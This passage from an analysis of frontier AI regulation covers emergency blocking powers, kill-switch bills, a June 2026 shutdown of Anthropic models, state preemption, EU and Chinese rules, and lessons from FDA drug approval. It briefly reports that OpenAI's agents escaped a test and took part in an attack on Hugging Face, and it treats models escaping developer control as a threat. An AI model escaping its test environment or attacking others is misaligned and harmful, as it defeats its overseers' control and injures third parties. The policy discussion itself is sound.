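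The framework offers several ways to limit that power. One would require the agency to sue instead of imposing penalties itself. In urgent cases it could impose temporary measures, which would lapse if a court didn't uphold them. Another would let the agency act only on specific violations, including a finding by the developer or its evaluator that the risk was too high, and not on its own view of the risk. This protects developers from officials who dislike them, but it leaves the agency unable to act if a lenient evaluator finds nothing wrong.

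#### Anthropic's narrower draft

Anthropic's October draft bill would allow a model to be blocked only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, which are California's thresholds for catastrophe. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

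Stanciuc reports that Shakeel Hashim, writing for the newsletter Transformer, criticised the draft for making models much harder to block than they would be under the FRONTIER Act. Hashim also objected that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that the lack of licensing would encourage evaluator shopping.

A comparison with the June framework supports the first criticism. The framework's option for agency review required a significant risk but not an imminent one, and it covered automated AI research as well as the draft's three dangers. The damage threshold also excludes many incidents. Baker Botts observes that none of the incidents leading AI companies had recently disclosed caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. A less damaging incident could still reveal an imminent risk, but officials would have to convince a judge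 of that.

Whether the government should suspend a model before or after a hearing depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose an unsafe model has a 1 percent chance each week of causing $10 billion in damage. Leaving it running during a week of hearings would cause $100 million in damage on average. If officials wrongly suspend a safe model for that week, a large developer loses about $19 million in profit. Suspending first is then better if more than about 16 percent of the models officials suspend are unsafe. If customers also lose $50 million because they can't use the model, that threshold rises to about 41 percent. Under these assumptions, a quick provisional order followed by a prompt hearing looks better, but the result would change with the size of the danger and the number of businesses that relied on the model.

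On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a broader power that would let the government block training or deployment when a model's capabilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, InfoCom reports. That condition could be met well before a catastrophe was imminent, and the power would also cover the research stage.

#### Kill switches

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House in July. It would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems. After a reportable incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026).

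The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, but the bill might not have covered that attack. It excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, and the model mainly responsible was never meant for release. The bill also applies only to operators that earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, which could exclude a new model in its first months on the market.

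Anthropic opposes a requirement to build switches that can turn off an entire model. In an October letter to California's governor, described in CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*, it favoured narrower steps such as disabling one agent or cutting off one customer. If a single customer misuses a model, cutting off that customer is better than shutting out everyone else. But narrower steps wouldn't be enough if every copy of the model had the same dangerous flaw, so a developer should be able to turn off the entire model as well as a single agent or customer's access.

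The proposals give the decision to very different people.

| Proposal | Who can stop a model | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Only the developer | Its own judgement after a CAISI evaluation |
| Gottheimer–Lawler bill | The government, through NSA recommendations | Cyber, chemical, biological or radiological danger |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The law bars deployment automatically | The developer hasn't complied with the testing programme |
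| Anthropic's June framework | An agency, or a court at its request | Missing or poor evaluation, or significant catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's October draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Foreseeable and imminent catastrophe from one of three causes |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | A reportable incident |

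The European Commission can already require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. In September, a bipartisan group of US senators discussed a power to block unsafe models, under which companies could challenge a block in federal court. CNA reported in late October that the proposal hadn't moved forward.

### The June 2026 directive

The US government stopped two models in June 2026 without any of these bills. President Trump's executive order of June 2 had directed agencies to create a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk. Much of the order dealt with general cybersecurity, and it gave federal agencies deadlines of 30 and 60 days to strengthen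 their defences, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026).

Later that month, the administration told Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models immediately, citing national security. It used export controls, the laws that limit which technologies Americans may supply to foreigners. The restriction also applied to foreign nationals living in the United States. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Anthropic said it couldn't enforce such a complicated rule without shutting the models down for everyone.

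The models stayed offline for nearly three weeks. Losing half its sales for 20 days would cost the giant almost $550 million, close to the largest fine it could face under the EU AI Act. A temporary shutdown can therefore be as severe as the heaviest formal penalty, and this one came without a public finding or a hearing.

According to the Cato Institute, another private company had raised concerns about a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable's refusals. The government relied on verbal evidence, without a report from an expert evaluation. Anthropic said it had tested Fable with officials beforehand and received assurances that the model was safe. The administration lifted the restrictions after private talks, and Fable returned with new safeguards that pass users' requests to a weaker model more often. Outsiders never learned why the administration first considered the model too dangerous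 and then safe enough to return.

Cato concludes that the voluntary system became licensing in disguise, with fewer protections than a formal licensing system would have. It opposes requiring approval before release in a field that moves as fast as AI, but argues that a process set by Congress would at least provide public reasons, a way to appeal and limits on officials' power. It also warns that companies that refuse "pseudo-voluntary" tests will probably face retaliation.

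Cato's evidence doesn't fully support its warning. By its own account, Anthropic had cooperated with the tests and still had its models restricted. Cooperation gave Anthropic little protection, but the case is much weaker evidence of what happens to companies that refuse. The government can also argue that it had to act quickly. If a jailbreak gave foreign attackers access to a powerful hacking tool, waiting weeks for a full report could have been reckless, and publishing the details could have helped the attackers. That would justify a short emergency order, but officials could still have explained the general basis for it and what Anthropic had to fix.

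#### Why the criteria need to be public

Selective enforcement can restore the competitive advantage that a uniform rule is meant to remove. Suppose models from two competing developers, A and B, would each give testers dangerous help with cyberattacks in 4 percent of attempts. If officials suspend A's model for three weeks after a tip and never test B's, B can use that time to win A's customers. B also has a reason to search for faults in A's model and report them to the government.

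With a standard test and a published limit of 2 percent, officials would have to suspend both models, while a limit of 5 percent would keep both available. Officials could publish the limit, the type of test and what a developer must do to get its model reinstated, but keep the test questions secret so that developers and attackers couldn't prepare for them.

The FRONTIER Act's safeguards mostly help the company that receives an order, by letting it demand reasons and challenge them. Nothing in the summary requires the Secretary to test a competitor's equivalent model. Anthropic's June framework goes further by asking for consistent treatment of models with equivalent capabilities. The FRONTIER Act also requires reports to Congress on emergency orders every six months, and these would make some unequal treatment visible. The reports would be more useful if they also listed complaints that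 officials had decided not to pursue.

The FRONTIER Act also might not prevent a repeat of June. It would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but they could still issue an export-control order and claim it had a different purpose, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival. Anthropic's October draft would make this harder by barring every agency except Commerce from suspending a model. Anthropic had good reason to want that protection after its models went offline without a hearing, but its draft would also give the government a much narrower power to act.

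### Liability after harm

A careless developer may also have to pay damages if the people it harmed sue. In an ordinary negligence case, they have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their injury. To decide what care was reasonable, courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it could have been expected to prevent.

The threat of a lawsuit could lead B to add the cheap safeguard that the FRONTIER Act's benefit test lets it leave out. B might pass its assessment without the safeguard, and its assessor might not recommend it, but after a disaster B would struggle to persuade a court that it had been careful.

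That incentive would largely disappear if following the regulations gave B a complete defence, known as a safe harbour. Anthropic and OpenAI both oppose a blanket safe harbour, and OpenAI wants developers to stay accountable for severe harms.

Khan objects that OpenAI's position isn't yet a legal standard. Congress would still have to decide how careful developers must be, who can sue, and whether compliance counts as evidence of care. She also points out that a rule about severe harms could leave people with smaller losses without a remedy. If an AI agent destroyed a hospital's records and caused $5 million in damage, far below the thresholds for catastrophe, the hospital would still need compensation.

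Liability works better when regulation produces good records. A victim's lawyer could use B's framework to show that B had promised a month of tests, and B's logs to show that it had skipped them. But B's staff may be reluctant to write down their worries if a lawyer could later use them in court. A law can counter this by requiring certain tests and records, so that a missing document counts against the company.

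Even with good records, a lawsuit comes too late for some harms, and it does little when victims can't trace the harm or the company can't pay. But lawsuits have an advantage over emergency orders because victims can bring them without waiting for officials to act. The FRONTIER Act would preserve generally applicable laws, so ordinary negligence claims would probably survive even where the bill displaced state rules written for frontier developers.

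## Developers in other states and countries

The FRONTIER Act would displace state rules for frontier developers. How much this matters depends on what replaces those rules and when. A federal law can preempt state law as a floor, which sets a minimum that states may exceed, or as a ceiling, which also stops states from requiring more.

Suppose federal law gives developers 15 days to report an incident and New York gives them 72 hours. If the federal rule is a floor, a developer that sells in New York must still report within 72 hours. If it is a ceiling, the developer has 15 days everywhere. Either way, two rivals that both sell in New York face the same deadline, so a floor can be as fair between them as a ceiling. A floor costs them more in legal fees, and it lets a state tighten the rule without waiting for Congress.

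A state can also regulate companies based elsewhere if they sell to its residents. In 2023, the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, even though nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. An AI developer could still challenge a particular state law, but being based in another state wouldn't be enough to win the case.

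### What section 9 would take from the states

Under Section 9 of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), as introduced, states could not "adopt or enforce" any law that puts "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. States would keep generally applicable laws, rules for companies that use AI, protections for children, and control over what their own agencies buy.

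The bill doesn't define "new". California could argue that a law it passed in 2025 isn't new, while a developer could reply that any duty beyond the federal ones is new. The sponsors' summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan supports the developer's reading, because it lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. A court would give more weight to the bill's text than to the summary, so the first lawsuit could take years to settle whether those laws still apply.

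An accountability rule needs a duty, evidence, a checker and a consequence, and section 9 mainly removes the evidence and the checker. A state could arguably still forbid the release of an unreasonably dangerous model and fine a company that released one. But it couldn't require the company to hand over its test results or let an auditor in, so it would usually learn of a violation only after the harm had occurred.

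The bill also blocks state requirements in areas where it imposes no federal duty. It bars states from requiring reports of incidents involving any AI model, but it requires reports only from developers of frontier models. If a company trained a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, half the federal threshold, it would not have to report incidents to the federal government, and no state could require it to report them either.

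State attorneys general who opt in could enforce the federal law, but the US attorney general would have priority. A federal lawsuit would bar new state lawsuits over the same violations and pause any already under way. If federal lawyers brought a weak case and settled it cheaply, a state with a stronger case might never get to argue it.

#### The gap between state and federal rules

Section 9 has no start date, so it would apply as soon as the president signed the bill, but several of the federal checks would come later. The dates below assume that the next Congress passes the same text and the president signs it on March 1, 2027.

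| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | States lose the power to enforce their own rules in the three areas |
| August 28, 2027 | Commerce's minimum requirements for safety frameworks and its rules for licensing assessors fall due |
| Early 2028 | The first yearly audits under Illinois law would have begun |
| March 1, 2028 | Large developers must have a compliance auditor |
| December 1, 2028 | Very large developers must have a licensed assessor, if Commerce licensed the first one a year earlier |

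The last date could be delayed indefinitely, because the duty to hire an assessor wouldn't start until Commerce licensed one. The states would still lose their power on the first day. An administration that disliked the law could therefore remove the state checks without ever creating the federal ones.

Congress could avoid the gap by preempting state law one subject at a time, as each federal replacement takes effect. Illinois would then keep its audits until federal audits began. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes an earlier draft, from June, in which the bill's two main authors proposed freezing state laws for three years instead. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the freeze focused on state laws that specifically regulate the development of models. If the federal system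 failed, the states would get their powers back, but only after three years.

### Who wants a ceiling

OpenAI calls its strategy "reverse federalism". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With Reverse Federalism Strategy* describes a plan to back similar laws in enough states to create something close to a national rule. OpenAI's June blueprint adds a second step, in which Congress would write the content of the state laws into federal law and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

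The first step has largely worked, because the three state laws share a template. But Illinois added mandatory audits, which annoyed some who wanted a common standard. Jeremy Kudon, who heads a coalition of AI start-ups, objected to the cost and to the departure from the shared model, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). In the same article, Jon Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called such requirements "foundational safeguards rather than the upper limit of accountability".

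The timing of the second step therefore matters a lot. If Congress had copied the California and New York laws in early 2026 and barred states from legislating further on the subject, Illinois could not have added audits. A ceiling limits the rules to what states have thought of by the day it takes effect, which is unwise when the July attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in all three laws.

In its June framework, Anthropic asks that federal law match the strongest measures the company proposes before it displaces state law. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, restated this position after Anthropic's draft bill leaked, in a post reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He wrote that preemption should be narrow and should come in exchange for a national policy stronger and broader than individual state laws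 can achieve. He also promised to clarify in the bill's wording that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model.

The draft Cimino was defending did not meet this condition. It gave the government a much narrower power to block models than the options in the June framework, but still preempted state law. The newsletter makes the same criticism and adds that the bill a company circulates shows what it would accept. Cimino replies that the draft was a starting point for discussion and left out some of what Anthropic wants. That may be so, but a legislator who received it could reasonably have taken it as an offer.

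According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, the rewritten FRONTIER Act would make federal law a minimum instead of a maximum, preempting only state laws that are less stringent. This would close most of the gap in the table, since almost any state duty is more stringent than a federal duty that hasn't started. It would also lead to disputes over what "less stringent" means. If one state requires reports within 24 hours but only when someone has died, and federal law allows 15 days but covers every loss of control, each rule is stricter in one respect. Congress could tell courts to compare deadlines and definitions separately, so that a developer would follow the stricter of each.

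#### The split over Massachusetts

Developers that agree a national law is needed can still disagree about a particular state law. In August 2026, the Massachusetts Senate was considering a proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risk every four months. Anthropic disagreed with OpenAI and Google over the proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, described it as an attempt to set the strictest state safeguards in the country.

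OpenAI's worry about confusion is partly justified. Illinois requires a yearly audit of whether a developer follows its own framework, Massachusetts would require three risk assessments a year, and the FRONTIER Act would require at least two from a federally licensed assessor. A model could pass in Illinois and fail in Massachusetts in the same month without contradiction, because the two checks measure different things. A developer could also give the same records to both states. The objection would be stronger if two states required incompatible tests, such as one that gives volunteers an hour and another that gives them a week.

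The split also gives some reason to doubt that big developers want regulation only to keep out small ones. If that were their only motive, OpenAI and Google should have welcomed an expensive state rule too. They may have preferred a cheaper barrier, but their opposition is at least as consistent with companies wanting common rules and disagreeing about how much to spend on complying with them.

#### After the November elections

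Republicans in Washington have tried several times to limit state AI laws. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to drop a moratorium on these laws, and that President Trump then ordered the Justice Department in December to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for broad preemption and opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI.

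The midterms made that harder to pass. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, Lau and colleagues report, and will control both chambers from January. They can pass a bill through the House without Republican votes, but in the Senate they would need four more votes to overcome a filibuster. Trump could then veto the bill, and overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies bipartisan openings but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

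If Congress does nothing, the state laws stay in force, so deadlock favours opponents of a federal ceiling on state rules. Democrats also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments. More states could pass frontier AI laws in 2027, and developers that want uniform national rules may then have to accept stricter ones.

### How the EU reaches foreign developers

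The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A developer outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there whom the authorities can contact about compliance. A developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold for systemic risk, so the notice can be due well before release.

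This works because Europe has customers whom developers don't want to lose. If the giant, the invented developer with $20 billion in yearly sales, earned a fifth of that in Europe and kept half of it after running costs, leaving would cost it $2 billion a year. Almost any plausible testing programme would cost less. A start-up with $1 million in European sales might well leave. Large companies also sometimes hold products back from Europe. In 2024, Meta said it would not offer a coming multimodal model in the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation, though that dispute had more to do with data protection than with catastrophic risk.

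Developers can also release their models at different times in different places. A and B could both launch in America on March 1 and in Europe on April 1, after finishing the tests Europe requires. Both would be delayed equally in Europe, but they would compete for American customers as before, and Americans would use the models untested for a month. The tests would still do some good in America, because a company that found a serious danger in March would have trouble explaining to a court why it fixed only the European version.

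#### The Code of Practice

The AI Act's duties are broad, and the Code of Practice of July 2025 turns them into specific measures. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. A developer that signs can use the Code to show that it meets its legal duties. One that doesn't sign has the same duties but must show compliance in some other adequate way. The Commission has warned that developers that don't sign may get more requests for information.

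The Commission's August 2025 list of the Code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. None of the leading Chinese developers was on the list.

A refusal therefore doesn't exempt a developer from the law, but it can make the standard less uniform. Google can follow a written measure, while Meta can propose its own and argue that it is as good. If the Commission accepts a weaker substitute, Meta gains the kind of advantage B had when it wrote itself an easier framework. Refusing could also hurt Meta, because it can't be sure what the Commission will accept.

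### The China objection

Opponents of strict American rules often argue that developers who don't have to follow them, especially those in China, would take the lead. This is the one-sided case from the first game, where A must follow the rule but B can skip the tests. The objection is strongest for people who think the leading country will gain a lasting military or economic advantage.

The competitive harm from a rule would depend on the size of the lead. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the estimate roughly indicates how far China is behind the frontier, though companies in both countries may have better models that they haven't released.

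Some rules would shorten a four-month lead once, while others would keep shortening it. The table assumes that Chinese developers keep up their present pace. The last row uses the earlier example of a model that lets researchers do six weeks' work in four.

| American rule | What happens to a four-month lead |
|---|---|
| A month of tests before each release, while research continues | Falls to three months and stays there |
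| Safety work that slows all research by 10 percent | Disappears after 40 months |
| A three-month wait before using each new model in research, with two new models a year | Disappears after 16 months |

The objection is therefore weak against tests before release and much stronger against rules for the research stage. Amodei's proposed waiting period would limit the research race among American developers, but it is also the kind of rule a foreign rival could exploit most.

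The table's assumption may overstate how much the American lead would shrink, though. A developer that is behind can train on a leader's published answers and copy ideas that the leader has shown to work. To the extent that Chinese developers do this, slower progress in America would slow them as well. But copying can't explain all Chinese progress, and a follower that catches up has to start developing its own ideas, so this reply only partly answers the objection.

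A second reply is that some safety rules protect the lead. A rival that steals a model's weights gains months of work at once. Suppose security rules cut the yearly chance of such a theft from 20 percent to 5 percent, and a theft would wipe out the four-month lead. The rules then save an average of 0.6 months of lead a year, enough to justify slowing research by 5 percent. The benefit could be smaller, because a thief gets one model but not the skill to build the next. The argument also supports only security rules, since a month of biological tests may save many lives but doesn't prevent theft.

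The US government can also protect its lead by limiting China's access to chips. China's best legal source of American computing power is Nvidia's H200 chip, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described as second-tier, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). By May 2026, Washington had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. In November it moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. Decisions on that scale could plausibly affect the lead more than a month of testing would, so a government can tighten safety rules and still compete.

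A short lag between American and foreign developers causes a different problem for domestic rules. If an American developer finds that its model can detect flaws in hospital software, a rule can make it add safeguards, but a foreign open-weight model may have the same ability four months later, and no law can withdraw it once it is released. If the American developer has to report what it found, hospitals can still use those four months to repair their software. Rapid reporting to the government is therefore more useful when foreign rivals are close behind.

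#### China's own rules

China also regulates its AI developers. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. In practice, regulators review chatbots before they launch, which is closer to approval than anything in the American state laws. But the review is largely about what a chatbot says, including political content the state wants to suppress, and a company can pass without showing that its model won't help someone make a virus.

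The measures also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover the research stage or services meant only for foreigners. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, discusses dangerous weapons and loss of control, but it is guidance, not law. The Seoul commitments, which Zhipu signed, are also voluntary. Chinese developers therefore face some regulatory delay without doing much of the safety work that a uniform rule would require.

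### The US-China dialogue

Only an agreement between the two governments could close that gap directly. They held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they agreed to hold another round in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

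Progress after that was slow. On November 10, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said technical-level talks had taken place but there was nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*. Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent listed the dialogue's aims, which included sharing good practice in testing advanced models (*Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Mint). That aim comes closest to a common rule for developers, since two countries that test the same way could compare their results.

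Bessent said the two presidents had agreed at their November 19 meeting that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. According to Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The same day, Trump told the other leaders at the summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*.

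By early December, the dialogue had produced a promised incident channel and an understanding about weapons, but no reported requirement that any developer test or delay a model. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December. If agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese company, an early call through the channel could stop Beijing from mistaking an accident for an attack by the US government. The call could make the next test safer only if the warning also reached the developers.

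### When only some rivals are covered

A country can make a foreign developer follow its rules if the developer needs its customers. In the first game, B gets 3 if both companies test and 4 if it alone skips the tests. Suppose skipping also shuts B out of every market that requires the tests, and those markets provide a share m of its payoff. B then gets 4 × (1 − m) from skipping, which is less than 3 when m exceeds one quarter. B would still skip the tests and lose the European market if only Europe required them and provided a fifth of its payoff, but it would test if America and Europe both required them and together provided 60 percent.

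Countries with similar rules can therefore achieve more together than separately, especially if they accept each other's evidence, as aviation authorities do. But they can't influence a developer by shutting it out of their markets if it has no sales there to lose. This is true of a Chinese developer that sells only at home and of one that gives its weights away, although a government could still forbid cloud companies in its territory to offer the model. A company that keeps its best model for internal research also has no sales of that model to lose.

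For those developers, the alternative is an agreement between governments, with some way to verify it. Large training runs are hard to hide. At the earlier rate of 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, a run of 10^26 operations would keep about 32,000 chips busy for 90 days, and inspectors could count chips and measure electricity use. Those checks could help confirm that a country had stopped a large run, but not that a developer had spent a month testing whether its model helps people make biological weapons, because a month of tests can look much like an idle month from outside. An agreement on testing would need inspectors who could see the developer's records. Even in the United States, the evaluators now working inside AI companies have had to negotiate for that access.

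## How medicines are approved, and what carries over

No American law requires developers to prove a frontier model safe before releasing it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds medicines to that standard, and people who want stricter rules for AI often point to it. In spring 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced models to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. The White House later appeared to soften that position, according to Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026). In October, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called for a similar system, according to Shibu's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (2026).

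### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

Suppose a company finds a compound that relieves pain in rats. Before giving it to people, the company must send the FDA its animal results, manufacturing methods and a plan for the first trial. Reviewers have 30 days to look for unreasonable risks to the volunteers, according to Biotility's *Drug Development Overview*. The trial can then start unless they impose a "clinical hold", which lasts until the company fixes the problem. They can also stop a trial that is already running. Senior managers review every hold for consistency, according to the FDA's *Drug Development and Review Definitions*.

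Trials normally have three phases. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, usually healthy, to learn what doses they tolerate. In phase 2, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 usually involves thousands of patients and covers different doses, drug combinations and kinds of patient, according to the Florida Department of Health. In the later phases, the FDA can also block a trial whose design clearly can't meet its objectives.

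The company then submits an application with all its animal and human data, including the trials that went badly. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. It aims to act on at least 90 percent of standard applications within ten months, and has a six-month goal for urgent ones. It has traditionally expected two large controlled trials, but since 1997 the law has let it accept one trial plus supporting evidence.

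The FDA must refuse approval if the company hasn't shown that the drug is safe for the use on its label, or hasn't provided substantial evidence that it works. It must also refuse if the label is misleading or the company can't manufacture the drug reliably, so inspectors may visit the factory before the decision. Whether a drug counts as safe depends on its benefit. The FDA may approve a cancer drug that sometimes damages the heart if patients live longer with it, but it would reject a headache pill that did the same damage.

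After approval, the FDA collects reports of side effects and searches health records for patterns. It can require further studies, change the warnings or take the drug off the market. But its power drops sharply once a drug is approved, according to AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). The company no longer needs the FDA's consent to start selling the drug, so the FDA has to act against a product that is already earning money.

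### Two disasters and two laws

In 1937, the S.E. Massengill company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat. The law didn't require toxicity testing, and the company's laboratory had checked only the liquid's flavour, appearance and smell. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the remaining 234 gallons, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier AI models. They could legally seize it only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

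In 1938, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But if the FDA didn't object within a set period, normally 60 days, the company could start selling it. In 1960, the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the evidence inadequate. To stop the drug from going on sale by default, she had to keep declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the review period each time. By late 1961, doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide.

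Merrell had meanwhile given thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it called testing. *Certified Safe* cites 17 abnormal births that the drug caused in the United States. Under the 1962 law, companies could no longer sell a drug just because the FDA had missed a deadline, and they now needed the agency's permission to test drugs in people. They also had to prove that a drug worked.

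Both gaps could reappear in AI law. Like the 1938 law, OpenAI's blueprint and the Gottheimer–Lawler bill would grant permission by default when the regulator misses a deadline, and a developer could copy Merrell by calling its customers' early access a trial. Permission by default can make sense when few people are exposed. The FDA still uses it for the first trial in people, where a missed warning puts a few closely watched volunteers at risk, but it makes much less sense for a release to millions of people.

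### What approval does to competition

An approval requirement would change the payoffs in the first game between developers A and B. A developer that skipped the tests would have nothing to sell, so its payoff would fall to 0, while one that ran them would still get at least 3.

Drug companies still race to be first to market, but they must complete trials before they can sell a drug. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as required testing combined with a regulator's veto, and argue that each makes the other more effective. The FDA usually wants more evidence than a company would gather on its own, so companies test more. A company that misleads the FDA about one drug may also have more trouble getting its next one approved.

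AI Now adds that this system produces knowledge as well as safer drugs, because companies have to study their products to sell them. Society might otherwise never have paid for much of that research.

Insurers, doctors and pharmacists help the FDA enforce the ban on unapproved drugs. Insurers generally won't pay for them, and doctors and pharmacists risk their licences by handling them. Frontier AI has no comparable group of professionals between the developer and the user. A developer can sell directly to millions of people, or use an unapproved model itself.

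### Where commercial pressure survives

Drug companies design and pay for most of their own trials, so although the FDA can refuse a drug, it depends on the drug's maker for the evidence. Merck's painkiller Vioxx shows how much this dependence matters. The FDA approved it in May 1999, about five months after a rival painkiller, Celebrex. Each company hoped to show that its drug caused fewer stomach ulcers than older painkillers.

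To support that claim, Merck ran a trial called VIGOR in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. It compared Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller, and excluded people who were taking aspirin to protect their hearts. Vioxx roughly halved serious stomach problems. But 20 people taking it had heart attacks, compared with four taking naproxen.

Merck's explanation was that naproxen protected the heart, which would make Vioxx look worse by comparison. The trial had no placebo group, for the good medical reason that a placebo would have left people in pain for months. But without one, the trial could neither confirm nor rule out the explanation that suited Merck.

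The published paper counted only 17 of the 20 heart attacks. The journal's editors later said that at least two of the authors had known about the other three well before publication. Merck had given the FDA the full count, which became public in February 2001. The label didn't include the new information about heart risks until April 2002, after long negotiations between Merck and the FDA.

Clearer evidence came from a trial that compared Vioxx with a placebo to see whether it prevented growths in the bowel. Each year, about 1.50 of every 100 people taking Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 0.78 of every 100 taking the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

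At those rates, a shorter trial could miss the danger. If 1,000 people took Vioxx for three months, about four would have such an event, compared with two on a placebo, a difference that chance could easily produce. But if a million people took it for a year, there would be about 7,200 extra events. Graham and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, though they had to extrapolate from much smaller studies.

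In 2007, Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the Vioxx lawsuits. That was less than two years of sales at the drug's 2003 level of about $2.5 billion. Also in 2007, Congress gave the FDA power to order safety studies and label changes after a drug is approved.

An AI developer can also choose a flattering comparison. Suppose volunteers succeed at a dangerous laboratory task 10 percent of the time without AI, 25 percent with developer A's previous model and 30 percent with its new one. A could report that the new model adds only 5 percentage points, although volunteers using it succeed three times as often as those without AI. A regulator should therefore specify the comparison as well as the test.

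#### Unpublished trials, fees and late studies

Companies can also publish their good results and leave out the bad ones. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (2008), Turner and colleagues examined 74 trials that companies had registered with the FDA. The agency considered 38 positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, three appeared with a clearly negative result, 11 appeared in a way that made them look positive, and 22 never appeared. A doctor reading the journals would have thought that 94 percent of the trials had succeeded, while the FDA's figure was 51 percent. A law that gives officials every test result therefore protects the public better than system cards alone, especially if officials publish their own analysis.

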